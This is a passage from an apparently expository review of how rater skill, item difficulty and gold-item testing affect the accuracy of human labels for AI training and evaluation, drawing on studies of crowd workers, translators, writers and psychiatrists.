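| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 97% | 95% |
| o1-pro | 58% | 95% |
| o1-pro, prompted to evade detection | 48% | 92% |

Annotator 3 was slightly more accurate than the others over the first three sets, but missed every AI article in the last one. Annotator 3 had relied too heavily on informality as a sign of human writing, and that clue stopped working with o1-pro. Nobody could have predicted this failure from the earlier accuracy. This is only one person, whom we picked out after seeing the results, but the case shows how an easier test can hide a difference between raters that becomes very large on harder items.

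Recognising AI writing seems to depend more on familiarity with it than on knowledge of the subject. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. It also reports that running coaches often could not identify AI-written training plans and that spine surgeons could not identify AI-written application statements. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), people who said they were familiar with fake news judged the source of news texts more accurately, but the correlation was 0.35, which explains only about an eighth of the variation.

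Experts outside Russell and colleagues' small group have also been highly accurate. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), expert annotators averaged 87.6% over about 9,000 examples in several languages. Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may leave different or fewer clues.

### Seven sets of crowd labels

The studies so far recruited people likely to differ in skill, but most labelling projects take whoever signs up on a crowdsourcing site. In *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, Burrell and Schoenebeck examined seven public data sets in which crowd workers chose between two labels and the right answer was known.

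They fitted Dawid and Skene's model, in which all items with the same true answer are equally hard, and several models that give each item its own difficulty. They compared the models by cross-validation, which fits a model to nine-tenths of the items and scores its predictions on the rest, and by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for each extra parameter. In the table, "equal" means that Dawid and Skene's model did best, and "varying" means that a Rasch model fitted separately to items with each true answer did best.

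| Task | Labels per item | Difficulty by cross-validation | Difficulty by BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tweet positive or negative? | 5 | Varying | Equal |
| Is the web page relevant to the search? | 6 | Equal | Equal |
| Does one statement follow from another? | 10 | Equal | Equal |
| Which event happened first? | 10 | Equal | Equal |
| Is the smile genuine? | 12 | Varying | Varying |
| Is the film-review sentence positive? | 20 | Varying | Varying |
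| Does the image show a certain bird? | 39 | Varying | Varying |

Burrell and Schoenebeck gave more weight to cross-validation, so they counted four data sets in favour of varying difficulty and three against. For the four in favour, the Rasch model implies that the gap in percentage points widens as items get harder, at least until unskilled raters fall well below 50%. Nobody measured this widening directly.

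Letting items also differ in discrimination (how sharply success rises with ability) never improved the fit. The researchers did not test a model with a guessing floor, because it took too much computing, so the results can't show whether accuracy on the hardest items levels off at 50%.

Both methods favoured varying difficulty only in the three data sets with the most labels per item. This may be a coincidence, but the BIC's penalty for added parameters is harder to overcome when each item has few labels. With 8,000 labels, as in the entailment data (the "does one statement follow from another" task), each added difficulty parameter must raise the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by about 4.5. If raters are right 80% of the time on average, an item that all ten of its raters got right can raise it by only about 2.2. Moderate differences in difficulty could therefore exist without the BIC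 favouring a model that included them.

Cross-validation also had limited power to detect them, because the researchers held out whole items and the model had no labels from which to estimate how hard those items were. Knowing the difficulty of the other items could help only indirectly, by improving the estimates of raters' ability. "Equal" in the table is therefore best read as "no benefit from modelling difficulty".

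In all seven data sets, workers' accuracy depended on which of the two labels was correct. For the typical worker, the difference in accuracy between the two labels ranged from 6.5 points on film reviews to 41 on birds. Items with one label may have been harder, or workers may have leaned towards one label, as the fingerprint examiners did.

### Two analyses of the entailment data

Han and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that Dawid and Skene's model misdescribes real labels because it leaves out item difficulty. They tested it on about 4,000 dental X-rays, which five dentists had each checked for early decay, and on entailment labels from nearly 200 crowd workers. The entailment labels came from the same 2008 collection that Burrell and Schoenebeck used, although Burrell and Schoenebeck count 800 pairs of statements and Han and colleagues count roughly 3,000.

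Burrell and Schoenebeck knew the true answers and asked which model did best. Han and colleagues treated the true answers as unknown and tested whether each of 18 models could have produced the labels at all, a test that even the best available model can fail. They simulated new labels from each fitted model and compared them with the real ones by how many positive labels each rater gave and how many each item received.

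On the X-rays, only three models passed both checks, and all three included item difficulty. Dawid and Skene's model reproduced the totals for each dentist but not for each X-ray. It predicted too many X-rays on which the dentists split and too few on which they agreed.

On the entailment labels, every model failed the item check. Han and colleagues count three models as passing the rater check: Dawid and Skene's, one that added difficulty, and one that added both difficulty and discrimination. Of these, Dawid and Skene's predicted left-out labels best, by a small margin. So on the data both teams used, they broadly agree that adding difficulty to Dawid and Skene's model does not improve its predictions.

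Items in the entailment data may still differ in difficulty. The models that included item difficulty came closer to the real spread of votes across items, though they failed the formal check. Of all 18 models, the one that best predicted left-out labels let items differ in difficulty but treated all raters as the same. That model failed both checks, so it can't be the whole explanation, but its accuracy on left-out labels suggests that Dawid and Skene's model leaves out something about the items.

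The X-ray result is stronger evidence that difficulty matters, even though it comes from only five labels per item. Han and colleagues could detect difficulty with so few labels partly because they assumed in advance that item difficulties follow a bell curve, so they did not have to justify including each one separately. It also helped that they left out one label at a time, which kept the item's other labels available for estimating its difficulty.

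### Difficulty defined by the raters' own mistakes

Researchers often call an item hard because many raters got it wrong, then measure the skill gap using the same labels, which is partly circular. Suppose ten raters label each item, every rater is right 80% of the time, and all the items are equally hard. Some items will still get more wrong labels than others by chance. If we split the items in half by how many raters got them right, accuracy will be about 19 points higher on the "easy" half than on the "hard" half.

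Burrell and Schoenebeck measured this effect in real data. For one of the two classes of entailment items, accuracy was 24.2 points higher on the apparently easy half. When they shuffled the labels among the items, which removes any real difference in difficulty, the gap was still 23.9 points. Shuffling reduced the gap much more on the bird images, from 17.6 to 11.1 points for one class and from 26.6 to 12.5 for the other.

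The same mistake can make the skill gap appear to widen with difficulty when it doesn't. If one rater is right on 95% of items and another on 80%, and no item is harder than any other, the true gap is 15 points everywhere. If we call an item easy when both raters get it right, 76% of items are easy, and the gap on them is zero by definition. On the remaining 24%, the better rater is right 79% of the time and the worse one 17%, a gap of 62 points.

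In *Explainable transfer learning ensemble AI model for lung ultrasound pneumothorax detection*, 11 clinicians read 48 scans for a collapsed lung. Their accuracy ranged from 64.6% to 93.8%. All 11 were right on the same 18 scans, so on the other 30 the least accurate clinician must have been right on about 43% and the most accurate on 90%. The gap between them was therefore 0 points on the first group and 47 on the second. Some of that difference is probably a real effect of difficulty, but sorting scans by whether every clinician got them right would have produced some difference in any case.

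Disagreement between raters has the same weakness as a measure of difficulty. *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* classed wildlife photographs as difficult when volunteers' answers were spread across many species, and recalculated this after each new answer. This is a sensible way to decide which photographs need more volunteers, but it is poorly suited to testing whether skill matters more on difficult photographs.

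Asking people how hard an item is avoids measuring difficulty by their mistakes, but it brings other problems. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, clinicians judged facial skin lesions and rated their difficulty. On the lesions they called easy, accuracy was 79% at skill level I and 82.6% at skill level III. The gap is small, as expected, but clinicians at different levels may have called different lesions easy. Relying on experts' opinions of difficulty is not safe either, because *Using Bumble Bee Watch to investigate the accuracy and perception* of bumblebee identification found that experts were not clearly better than ordinary users at ranking which species were hard to identify from photographs.

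A better solution is to set the difficulty independently, as Tangen and colleagues did with their database search. Where that is impossible, researchers can use one group of raters to measure difficulty and another to measure the gap, though this needs many labels per item. In *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments* (Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025), 376 people each judged the same 1,200 general-knowledge claims and were right about 62% of the time on average. Researchers could use half of these people's answers to measure the difficulty of each claim and the other half's to measure how much skill mattered at each level of difficulty.

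### Crowds with few experts

Burrell and Schoenebeck found that exceptionally reliable workers clearly mattered only in the bird data. In most of the other datasets, a minority of poor workers pulled the average down, so the typical worker was above average. The best workers were not much more accurate than the typical one. They conclude that relying on experts within a crowd may be misguided, since the majority vote of a few typical workers can be as accurate as one expert and cheaper.

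This conclusion applies only to the people in those crowds. If fingerprint examination takes years to learn, a study that recruited only students would also have found that the best participants were little better than the rest. It would have been wrong to infer from that that skill doesn't matter in examining fingerprints.

The bird data are useful because the crowd contained a distinct group of better workers, and all 39 workers labelled all 108 images. In *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd) Supplementary Material*, Burrell and Schoenebeck searched for what they call diabolical tasks, which most non-experts get wrong and most experts get right. They found 27, a quarter of the images. Adding more unskilled raters would make the majority vote worse on these misleading images.

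The true number may be lower, because the researchers used accuracy on the same images to decide who was an expert, so some images would meet the definition by luck. Experts were so common in this crowd that the majority of all workers was still right on 17 of the 27. Identifying the experts would therefore have corrected the majority's answer on at most 10 images, or 9% of the total. In a crowd with fewer experts, the majority would probably have been wrong on more of the 27.

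## Measured gaps when raters compare model answers

Most comparisons between chatbot answers have no answer key, so researchers usually check raters against other people, such as the project's own staff or professionals in the field. When the raters and the reference group disagree, either group may be wrong, or they may want different things from an answer.

### OpenAI's summarisation project

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI hired raters to choose between pairs of short summaries of Reddit posts. In OpenAI's previous project, Ziegler and colleagues had found that raters and researchers had different ideas of a good summary. This time the researchers gave new raters a paid training round, explained their own choices on some of the pairs, and kept only raters who were quick enough and agreed with them often enough. The researchers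 wanted summaries that they themselves would judge good, so agreement with a researcher is the closest measure of accuracy in this project.

The difficulty of a pair depended on where the summaries came from. The hardest pairs were two summaries by the same model, which had been trained with reinforcement learning and set to give more varied output. The easiest pairs were a summary by a model trained only to imitate human examples and one written by the post's author. The table shows how often people chose the same summary.

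| Who is compared | Hardest pairs | Easiest pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | about 65% | about 80% |
| Least proficient raters and a researcher | about 65% | – |
| Most proficient raters and a researcher | – | about 85% |

The two missing figures would show whether the skill gap widens with difficulty. The other figures suggest little gap between raters and researchers on the hardest pairs, since even the least proficient raters agreed with a researcher about as often as another researcher did. If researchers make independent mistakes, 65% agreement means that each is right about 77% of the time, and so are these raters. By the same reasoning, a researcher is right 89% of the time on the easiest pairs and the best raters are right 95% of the time. The published figures are too rounded for these estimates to be precise, but they give no reason to treat the researchers as the more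 skilled group.

On the set of pairs that researchers had labelled most often, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points) and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points), a difference that could easily be chance. The project had already turned away or dismissed the raters who agreed least, so these figures are weak evidence of how unselected people would have done.

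Agreement between researchers rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. They may have pointed out details that a colleague had missed, in which case much of the original disagreement came from mistakes. They may also have persuaded each other on matters of taste.

Raters also recorded their confidence in each choice on a nine-point scale. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing the raters with the poorest agreement didn't help either. This makes sense if most of the doubtful labels were somewhat more likely to be right than wrong, because they would still carry information.

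### Experts and crowd workers on the same comparisons

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a gap that grows with difficulty. It analyses MultiPref, a public corpus of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale.

The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the comparisons, which left no majority expert judgment. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers also agreed with each other. The experts and the crowd workers picked opposite winners on 9.2% of these. On another 14.4%, one group picked a winner and the other called a tie.

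Jha describes the 9.2% as a lower bound, because people are more likely to be unanimous when a comparison is easy. This is about 265 comparisons, or 2.5% of the whole corpus. In most of the other comparisons, at least one group had no agreed verdict, so a reversal was not possible.

Jha concludes that disagreement between experts and crowds is not concentrated on hard cases. Jha sorted the comparisons into thirds by the difference in overall quality between the two models, treating closely matched models as harder to compare. The majority labels of experts and crowds differed on 48.1% of comparisons in the most closely matched third, 50.3% in the middle third and 51.4% in the third with the widest gap.

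This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the sorting used the quality of the models, not of the individual answers. A strong model and a weak one may both answer a simple question perfectly, and one of two equally good models may get a question wrong that the other gets right. The six models' win rates spanned only about 20 points, which implies that the best model would beat the worst in only about two-thirds of their comparisons.

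One model was also 11 points from its nearest neighbour in the ranking, while the other five were all within 9 points of one another. The five pairs that include the outlier therefore have the widest gaps. If every pair of models appears equally often, those five pairs make up the whole last third. The sorting may have separated one unusual model from the rest more than it separated easy comparisons from hard ones.

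The three percentages also depend on how split votes are counted. They are about twice the 23.6% disagreement on unanimous comparisons, so they must include many comparisons where a group was split and a fixed rule chose its "majority" label. One such rule picks the first answer over a tie and a tie over the second answer, regardless of their content. A rule like this adds disagreement unrelated to quality and could hide a trend. Jha tried five ways of handling splits, and the share of opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%.

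Disagreement between skilled and unskilled raters does not measure the gap in their accuracy, so even a perfectly measured flat line would not show that the skill gap is constant. In the running example, a skilled and an unskilled rater would disagree on 4% of easy items and 43% of hard ones. On items that nobody can judge, they would disagree half the time even though they would be equally accurate.

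The 9.2% also doesn't measure how much more skilled the experts were. Suppose two skilled and two unskilled raters from the running example judged an even mix of easy and hard items. On items where the two members of each pair agreed, the pairs would pick opposite winners about 9% of the time. So a difference in skill could produce a figure like Jha's without any difference in taste. But both pairs would be internally unanimous on 65% of items, compared with 28% in MultiPref, so the example leaves out much of what makes real raters disagree.

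A second corpus suggests that taste, or at least something other than expertise, plays a large part. MT-Bench is a set of test questions for chatbots, and its creators and a group of recruited experts judged some of the same answers. Jha found that the two groups picked opposite winners in 8.5% of the 246 comparisons on which each group was unanimous. Both groups had a claim to expertise, yet they reversed each other almost as often as experts and crowd workers did in MultiPref.

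A better test would measure the difficulty of each item separately. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) did this for a different task, in which 165 crowd workers sorted texts into categories. Two crowd labels for the same text were 14 percentage points more likely to differ on the texts where AI models agreed least than on those where they agreed most. Crowd workers therefore disagreed more on harder texts, though this doesn't show that their accuracy fell further than an expert's would have.

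The same approach may work less well for preference comparisons. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students judge 720 pairs of chatbot answers in two ways, first scoring each answer on its own and then, in a separate round, choosing between the two. Only about a quarter of the pairs that caused sharp disagreement in one format did so in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the format than on the pair. But only two students judged each pair, so chance would have produced many mismatches even if some pairs were harder in both formats.

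Despite their disagreements, MultiPref's experts and crowd workers ranked the six models in the same order, because many differences cancel out in an average. Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one model would change place in a list of ten. Reward models learn from individual labels, so matching rankings don't show that expert and crowd labels are interchangeable.

### Confident wording hides factual errors

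Raters can check whether an answer contains a false statement. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowd workers to mark answers that contained factual errors, then carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. They used hidden instructions to make language models write some answers cautiously and others assertively. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

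| Tone of the answers | Crowd workers found an error | Researchers found an error | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5 |
| Not altered | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22 |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, but crowd workers reported the fewest errors in them. Even if every error they reported was real, they caught at most about 57% of the faulty cautious answers and 9% of the faulty assertive ones. Many of the assertive answers were therefore misleading items.

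This is one of the better tests of whether the gap widens, because the researchers made the errors harder to notice instead of inferring difficulty from the raters' mistakes. But the cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so tone wasn't the only thing that changed. The researchers also supplied the expert labels themselves, and they acknowledge that these may be biased.

The crowd workers were probably paying attention, since earlier in the study they gave lower ratings to answers that belonged to a different question over 97% of the time. But finding a false claim takes longer than noticing that an answer is off topic. Raters were told to look facts up and were paid 60 pence for each pair of answers. At the study's median pay of just over £13 an hour, a rater would have had less than three minutes to check two answers for seven kinds of error. Some of the gap may therefore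 reflect a lack of time rather than a lack of skill, in which case paying the same people to spend longer could narrow it.

The effect probably occurs in preference labels too. When Hosking and colleagues asked people for overall quality scores, the scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers sounded. Factual errors lowered the scores much less than refusals did.

### Professional translators and crowd workers

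As models improve, they make fewer obvious mistakes, and the ones that remain may be harder for unskilled raters to notice. Machine translation is a good place to look for evidence of this, because researchers in that field have compared professional and amateur judges for years.

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) re-examined Microsoft's claim that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers ranked translations by a human, Microsoft's system and Google Translate. The TrueSkill method turned these rankings into scores, with higher scores for better translations.

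| Translation | Professionals | Non-professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.25 | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | 1.20 | 0.94 |
| Google Translate | −3.46 | −2.27 |

Professionals and non-professionals both rated Google Translate far below the others. Only the professionals clearly separated the human translation from Microsoft's, while the difference in the non-professionals' ratings was small enough to be due to chance. We would expect this pattern if skill mattered most on close comparisons.

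The professionals' score difference between Microsoft and Google was 1.5 times the non-professionals', and their difference between the human translation and Microsoft was 2.7 times as large. Under the temperature formula from earlier, extra noise in the non-professionals' ratings should shrink both differences by the same factor, so they may also have missed some of the subtler faults altogether. But with only five judges, these ratios could easily change in a repeat of the study.

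*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger comparison at Google. Crowd workers and professional translators scored the same translations from 0 to 6. The table gives average scores for some of the English-to-German ones.

| Translation | Professionals | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two ordinary human translations | 5.16 | 5.31 |
| Other ordinary human translation | 4.90 | 5.20 |
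| Human translation, freely paraphrased | 4.32 | 5.04 |
| Best machine translation | 3.95 | 5.11 |
| Worst machine translation | 3.32 | 4.85 |

The professionals rated the second ordinary human translation 0.95 points above the best machine translation, but the crowd workers rated it only 0.09 points above. The crowd workers saw a larger difference between the best and worst machine translations, at 0.26 points, though this was still smaller than the professionals' 0.63.

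Crowd workers also scored the paraphrased translation below the best machine translation, while professionals scored it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers favour literal translations because they are easier to check against the source. The results were more extreme for Chinese to English, where professionals ranked the crowd's favourite of the ten translations seventh, and crowd workers put the professionals' second choice, a human translation, in seventh place.

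Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, point out that the studies that found crowd workers good enough had tested older, weaker systems. They suspect the finding no longer holds for good systems. The results above support this, although none of these studies had the same professionals and amateurs judge both old and new systems. Comparing weaker and stronger systems within a single study is the closest substitute.

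Professional raters' judgments also depend on how much of the text they see. Läubli and colleagues asked professional translators which of two translations, one human and one by Microsoft's system, better conveyed the meaning of the Chinese. On isolated sentences, they chose the machine 49.5% of the time and the human 41.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. On whole articles, they chose the machine 37% of the time and the human 52%. In one article, the system had given the same festival two different names in consecutive sentences, which nobody could notice from either sentence alone. If a developer showed expert raters only fragments, the raters couldn't use the expertise the developer was paying for.

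### Trained writers and general readers

In creative writing, better output narrowed the gap between skilled and unskilled raters. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers, nearly all from postgraduate creative writing programmes, imitate famous authors in passages of up to 450 words, and language models did the same. The writers and 131 members of the public then chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

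When the models worked only from instructions and sample passages, majority votes favored the human passage in 82.7% of pairs among the writers and 44% among the public, a gap of 38.7 points. After the researchers trained GPT-4o on each author's books, both groups preferred the AI passages. The writers chose them in 62.2% of pairs and the public in 68.9%, a gap of 6.7 points.

A majority vote doesn't show how divided the voters were. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) analysed individual choices in a larger version of the same experiment, with the same number of writers and 516 general readers. Its results imply the following rates for writing quality.

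| AI passages | Writers chose AI | General readers chose AI | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given instructions and samples | 27% | 57% | 31 |
| Model trained on the author's books | 58% | 70% | 12 |

The gap therefore shrank by more than half but didn't disappear. The two papers overlap too much to count as independent evidence.

This narrowing differs from the one that happens when a task becomes too hard for anyone. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the writers' agreement on quality rose after the extra training, from 0.41 to 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the writers had been guessing, their agreement would have fallen. General readers stayed close to chance, at 0.08 and 0.12.

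A more likely explanation is that the extra training removed the clichés and awkward phrases that had put the writers off. General readers had never minded these much, so removing them changed the writers' choices more. Whether the gap widens or narrows as models improve may depend on which faults disappear first. The faults that remained in translation were mainly ones that professionals noticed, while these passages lost the faults that only writers noticed.

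It is also unclear whether the original gap reflected a difference in skill. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that the public valued writing that flowed well and was easy to follow, while the writers paid more attention to the narrator's voice and the characters' inner lives. One member of the public complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for them. That complaint would be a mistake if the task was to judge how closely the passage resembled Wallace, but it can't be wrong about what the reader enjoys. A company that sells novels to the public might learn more from general readers than from writers.

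### Psychiatrists who disagree about safety

If lack of skill were the main cause of disagreement, highly qualified raters should mostly agree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three certified psychiatrists. After a 90-minute session to agree on how to use the scales, they rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health, scoring each on eight qualities, from empathy to potential harm.

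The psychiatrists' agreement was poor on all eight. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. The usual minimum for even fair agreement is 0.40. Such figures can exaggerate disagreement when the responses are similar, because raters have little real variation to detect. But the psychiatrists also differed in absolute terms, by as much as 1.7 points on average on one of the five-point scales.

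Raters disagreed most about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, where a typical rating was 0.60 points from the group's average, and least about ADHD, at 0.46 points. The difference between suicide and ADHD was only about 0.14 points, but larger than chance would explain. Disagreement didn't rise steadily with severity, since mild cases produced slightly more of it than moderate ones.

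The raters disagreed most about whether responses made the AI's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 on this measure and said in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Another was satisfied if the response didn't pretend to be therapy and suggested professional help. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that the second gave a 4.

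Jafari and colleagues argue that such disagreements come from different clinical philosophies and that better measurement can't resolve them. They seem right about the underlying values, but a developer could still settle this dispute by stating in the instructions whether a reminder is necessary. Unlike hiring more experienced psychiatrists, this would make the labels consistent, because the developer would have made the choice for the raters.

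The disagreement about suicide is harder to interpret, because it may reflect both different values and uncertainty about a matter of fact. Nobody can reliably tell whether a response makes someone more likely to come to harm, and the psychiatrists saw only one exchange and never learned what happened next. Jafari and colleagues cite a review which found that clinicians' predictions of suicide risk were only slightly better than chance. Experts with the same values could therefore still disagree about such cases.

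### Telling mistakes from values

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often have no real opinion and produce one because the task requires one, so some of their answers reflect neither a mistake nor a settled value. In one data set, a rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions.

They also examined PluriHarms, a data set in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. They counted raters as inconsistent if they gave very different scores to requests that meant nearly the same thing. The more consistent half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average, on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict of harmful or harmless on 18.6% of requests.

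That doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. Some would have changed if the researchers had removed the same number of raters at random, especially where the vote was close. Raters can also be consistent because they use only one end of the scale. A rater who gives every request 100 will never contradict themselves, which could explain part of the link between consistency and high harm ratings. Still, developers can't treat inconsistency as harmless noise, because removing inconsistent raters moves the labels in a particular direction.

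Inconsistent answers may also come from a lack of knowledge. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a preference made up on the spot. But the second request was about increasing power output, which someone who knew little about reactors might have thought harmless. An engineer would probably have recognised both as dangerous, so the inconsistency could be due to a skill gap.

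To tell a rater's mistakes from their values, a developer can give the rater the missing information and ask again. This is more useful than repeating the same question, since a rater can repeat either. If a rater prefers the smoother summary of the sisters' loan, the developer could point out that it names the wrong borrower. A rater who then switches had made a mistake, while one who still prefers it cares more about style than accuracy. The researcher discussions at OpenAI came close to this test, but they mixed new information with pressure from colleagues. The test probably wouldn't change the psychiatrists' disagreement over reminders, because both could already see that most responses didn't contain one.

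## Testing raters with items whose answers are known

A developer can check raters by mixing gold items, whose answers are already known, into the ordinary work and counting each rater's mistakes. This is faster than asking raters to reconsider their labels one at a time, which would take too long on a large project. Gold items measure accuracy instead of agreement. *Users as Annotators* (2025) lists them among the standard checks on preference labels, though many preference comparisons have no true answer to test against.

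### From the answer key to a decision

Someone first labels a set of items, called gold items, carefully enough for the developer to treat the labels as an answer key. The developer then hides the gold items among the others in each rater's queue and compares the rater's labels with the key. A rater who scores badly may get a warning, miss a bonus or lose the job, and the developer may give that rater's other labels less weight.

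Most developers seem to choose the settings by habit. *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2016) reports that crowdsourcing projects typically make 10–30% of the work gold. It describes three research teams that collected labels for the same task, finding relations between things named in a text. One team used 20% gold and dropped workers below 80% accuracy, another used 30% and 85%, and the third used 13% and 67%. None of them explained how it chose these numbers. *QAScore* (2022), a study of machine-written questions, tested even more heavily, with quality checks making up 9 of the 20 items in each task.

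A pass mark means little unless we know how hard the gold items are. *SemStyle* (2018), a project on image captions, used clear examples as gold items and required 70% accuracy. In the running example, an unskilled rater would get 97% of easy items right and pass comfortably. With two possible labels, a skilled rater who judged only 41% of the easy items and guessed at random on the rest would still average 70%.

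The mix of correct answers matters too. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) describes a stricter test, with 10 gold items in every 50 and a pass mark of 95%. But the correct answer to all ten is "inappropriate", so a rater who gave that answer every time would score 100%.

Gold items can also help train workers. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to draw a box around every face in photographs with up to 14 faces. They scored the overlap between the workers' boxes and the correct ones from 0 to 100. Workers scored 73.7 under the usual arrangement and 75.5 when they saw the correct boxes immediately after each gold item. None of the five other changes the researchers tried raised the score. A bonus for each correctly boxed face lowered it to 59.5, perhaps because workers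 doubted they would get the bonus. A later version of the feedback scheme, with warnings and bonuses tied to gold results, raised accuracy 7.5% above the usual arrangement.

### How precise a gold score is

A score on a few gold items is only an estimate of a rater's accuracy. If the rater's true accuracy is p and there are n gold items, the standard error of the score is:

standard error = sqrt(p × (1 − p) / n)

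If a rater is right 60% of the time, their score on a 32-item test has a standard error of 8.7 percentage points. About one time in twenty, this rater will score below 43% or above 77%. The developer needs four times as many items to halve the standard error.

*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that scores on 32 items can be misleading. The researchers asked 280 people to judge from 20 seconds of conversation whether two speakers already knew each other. Separate panels read a transcript, heard the audio or watched the video, and nearly everyone judged 32 conversations. The best raters in each panel scored close to 75%, but Girard and colleagues found that chance would produce most of the spread between raters even if they all had the same ability. The transcript panel averaged 50%. If all 94 of its members had tossed coins, the best would typically have scored about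 72%.

Girard and colleagues also fitted a model that separates differences between raters from differences between conversations. The conversations varied six to seven times as much as the raters. The standard deviation of the raters' true ability was 0.10 to 0.14 in log-odds, or about 3 percentage points for raters near 50%. A member of the transcript panel who scored 75% should therefore expect about 52 or 53% on a new set, because most of the high score was luck. Measuring a rater's accuracy with a standard error of 3 points would take about 280 items.

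This result doesn't show that gold scores are always mostly luck. *FriendBench* recruited members of the public for a task that few people have trained for, so the raters' abilities may have been similar. In *Evaluating rater quality and rating difficulty in online annotation activities*, Organisciak, Efron and colleagues (2012) found that a rater's past performance was a key indicator of later performance. A gold score predicts future work well when raters' true accuracies differ by more than the standard error.

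Developers should trust short tests less when scores are noisy. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) simulated 31 workers who each answered 10 control questions. A method that penalised uncertain estimates of reliability selected fewer than 10 workers and produced more accurate results than spending the whole budget on the workers who appeared best.

*Auto-Features* (2026) judged some raters on very few items. The researchers used a language model's answers as the key for a set of car adverts, and removed one rater after 24 records and another after only 6. The removals were reasonable because people then read every affected record. Both raters had misunderstood the task, for example by linking the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather steering wheel. The researchers replaced the labels on these 30 records with the model's. Agreement between the human labels and the model then rose slightly,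 but this doesn't show that the labels improved, because some of them now came from the model.

### Easy gold finds carelessness and hard gold finds lack of skill

Suppose a developer wants to separate a good rater, with accuracy p₁, from a bad one, with accuracy p₂. The developer will accept a 5% chance of failing the good rater and a 5% chance of passing the bad one. Under the normal approximation, which treats scores as following a bell curve, a score falls more than 1.645 standard errors below a rater's true accuracy 5% of the time. The pass mark should therefore be 1.645 standard errors below p₁ and 1.645 standard errors above p₂. Both conditions hold when the number of gold items is:

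n = [1.645 × (sqrt(p₁(1 − p₁)) + sqrt(p₂(1 − p₂))) / (p₁ − p₂)]²

On hard items, skilled raters are right 84% of the time (p₁ = 0.84) and unskilled raters 60% of the time (p₂ = 0.60). The square roots of p(1 − p) are 0.367 and 0.490, which sum to 0.857. The test therefore needs n = (1.645 × 0.857 / 0.24)², or about 35 hard items, with a pass mark of about 74%.

The same formula applies to the careless expert from earlier (θ = 0.6 in the coin-toss formula), who gets 79% of easy items and 70% of hard ones right. The table shows how many gold items it takes to tell each bad rater from a skilled, careful one.

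| Bad rater | Easy gold items needed | Hard gold items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unskilled but careful | about 490 | about 35 |
| Skilled but careless (θ = 0.6) | about 18 | about 100 |

Easy gold items are good for detecting carelessness quickly but almost useless for detecting lack of skill. If 20% of the work is gold, a rater will have labelled nearly 2,500 items before easy gold can show that they are unskilled, compared with 175 for hard gold. Hard gold is poor at detecting carelessness, because even a skilled rater who tries makes many mistakes on it, and answering at random adds relatively few more.

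Mixing easy and hard items and reporting a single score wastes the easy items if the aim is to measure skill. On a random half-and-half mix, the skilled rater is right 91.5% of the time and the unskilled rater 78.5%, and telling them apart takes about 76 items. About 38 of these are hard, slightly more than a test of only hard items would need. It is better to score the two kinds separately and use the easy items only to check for carelessness.

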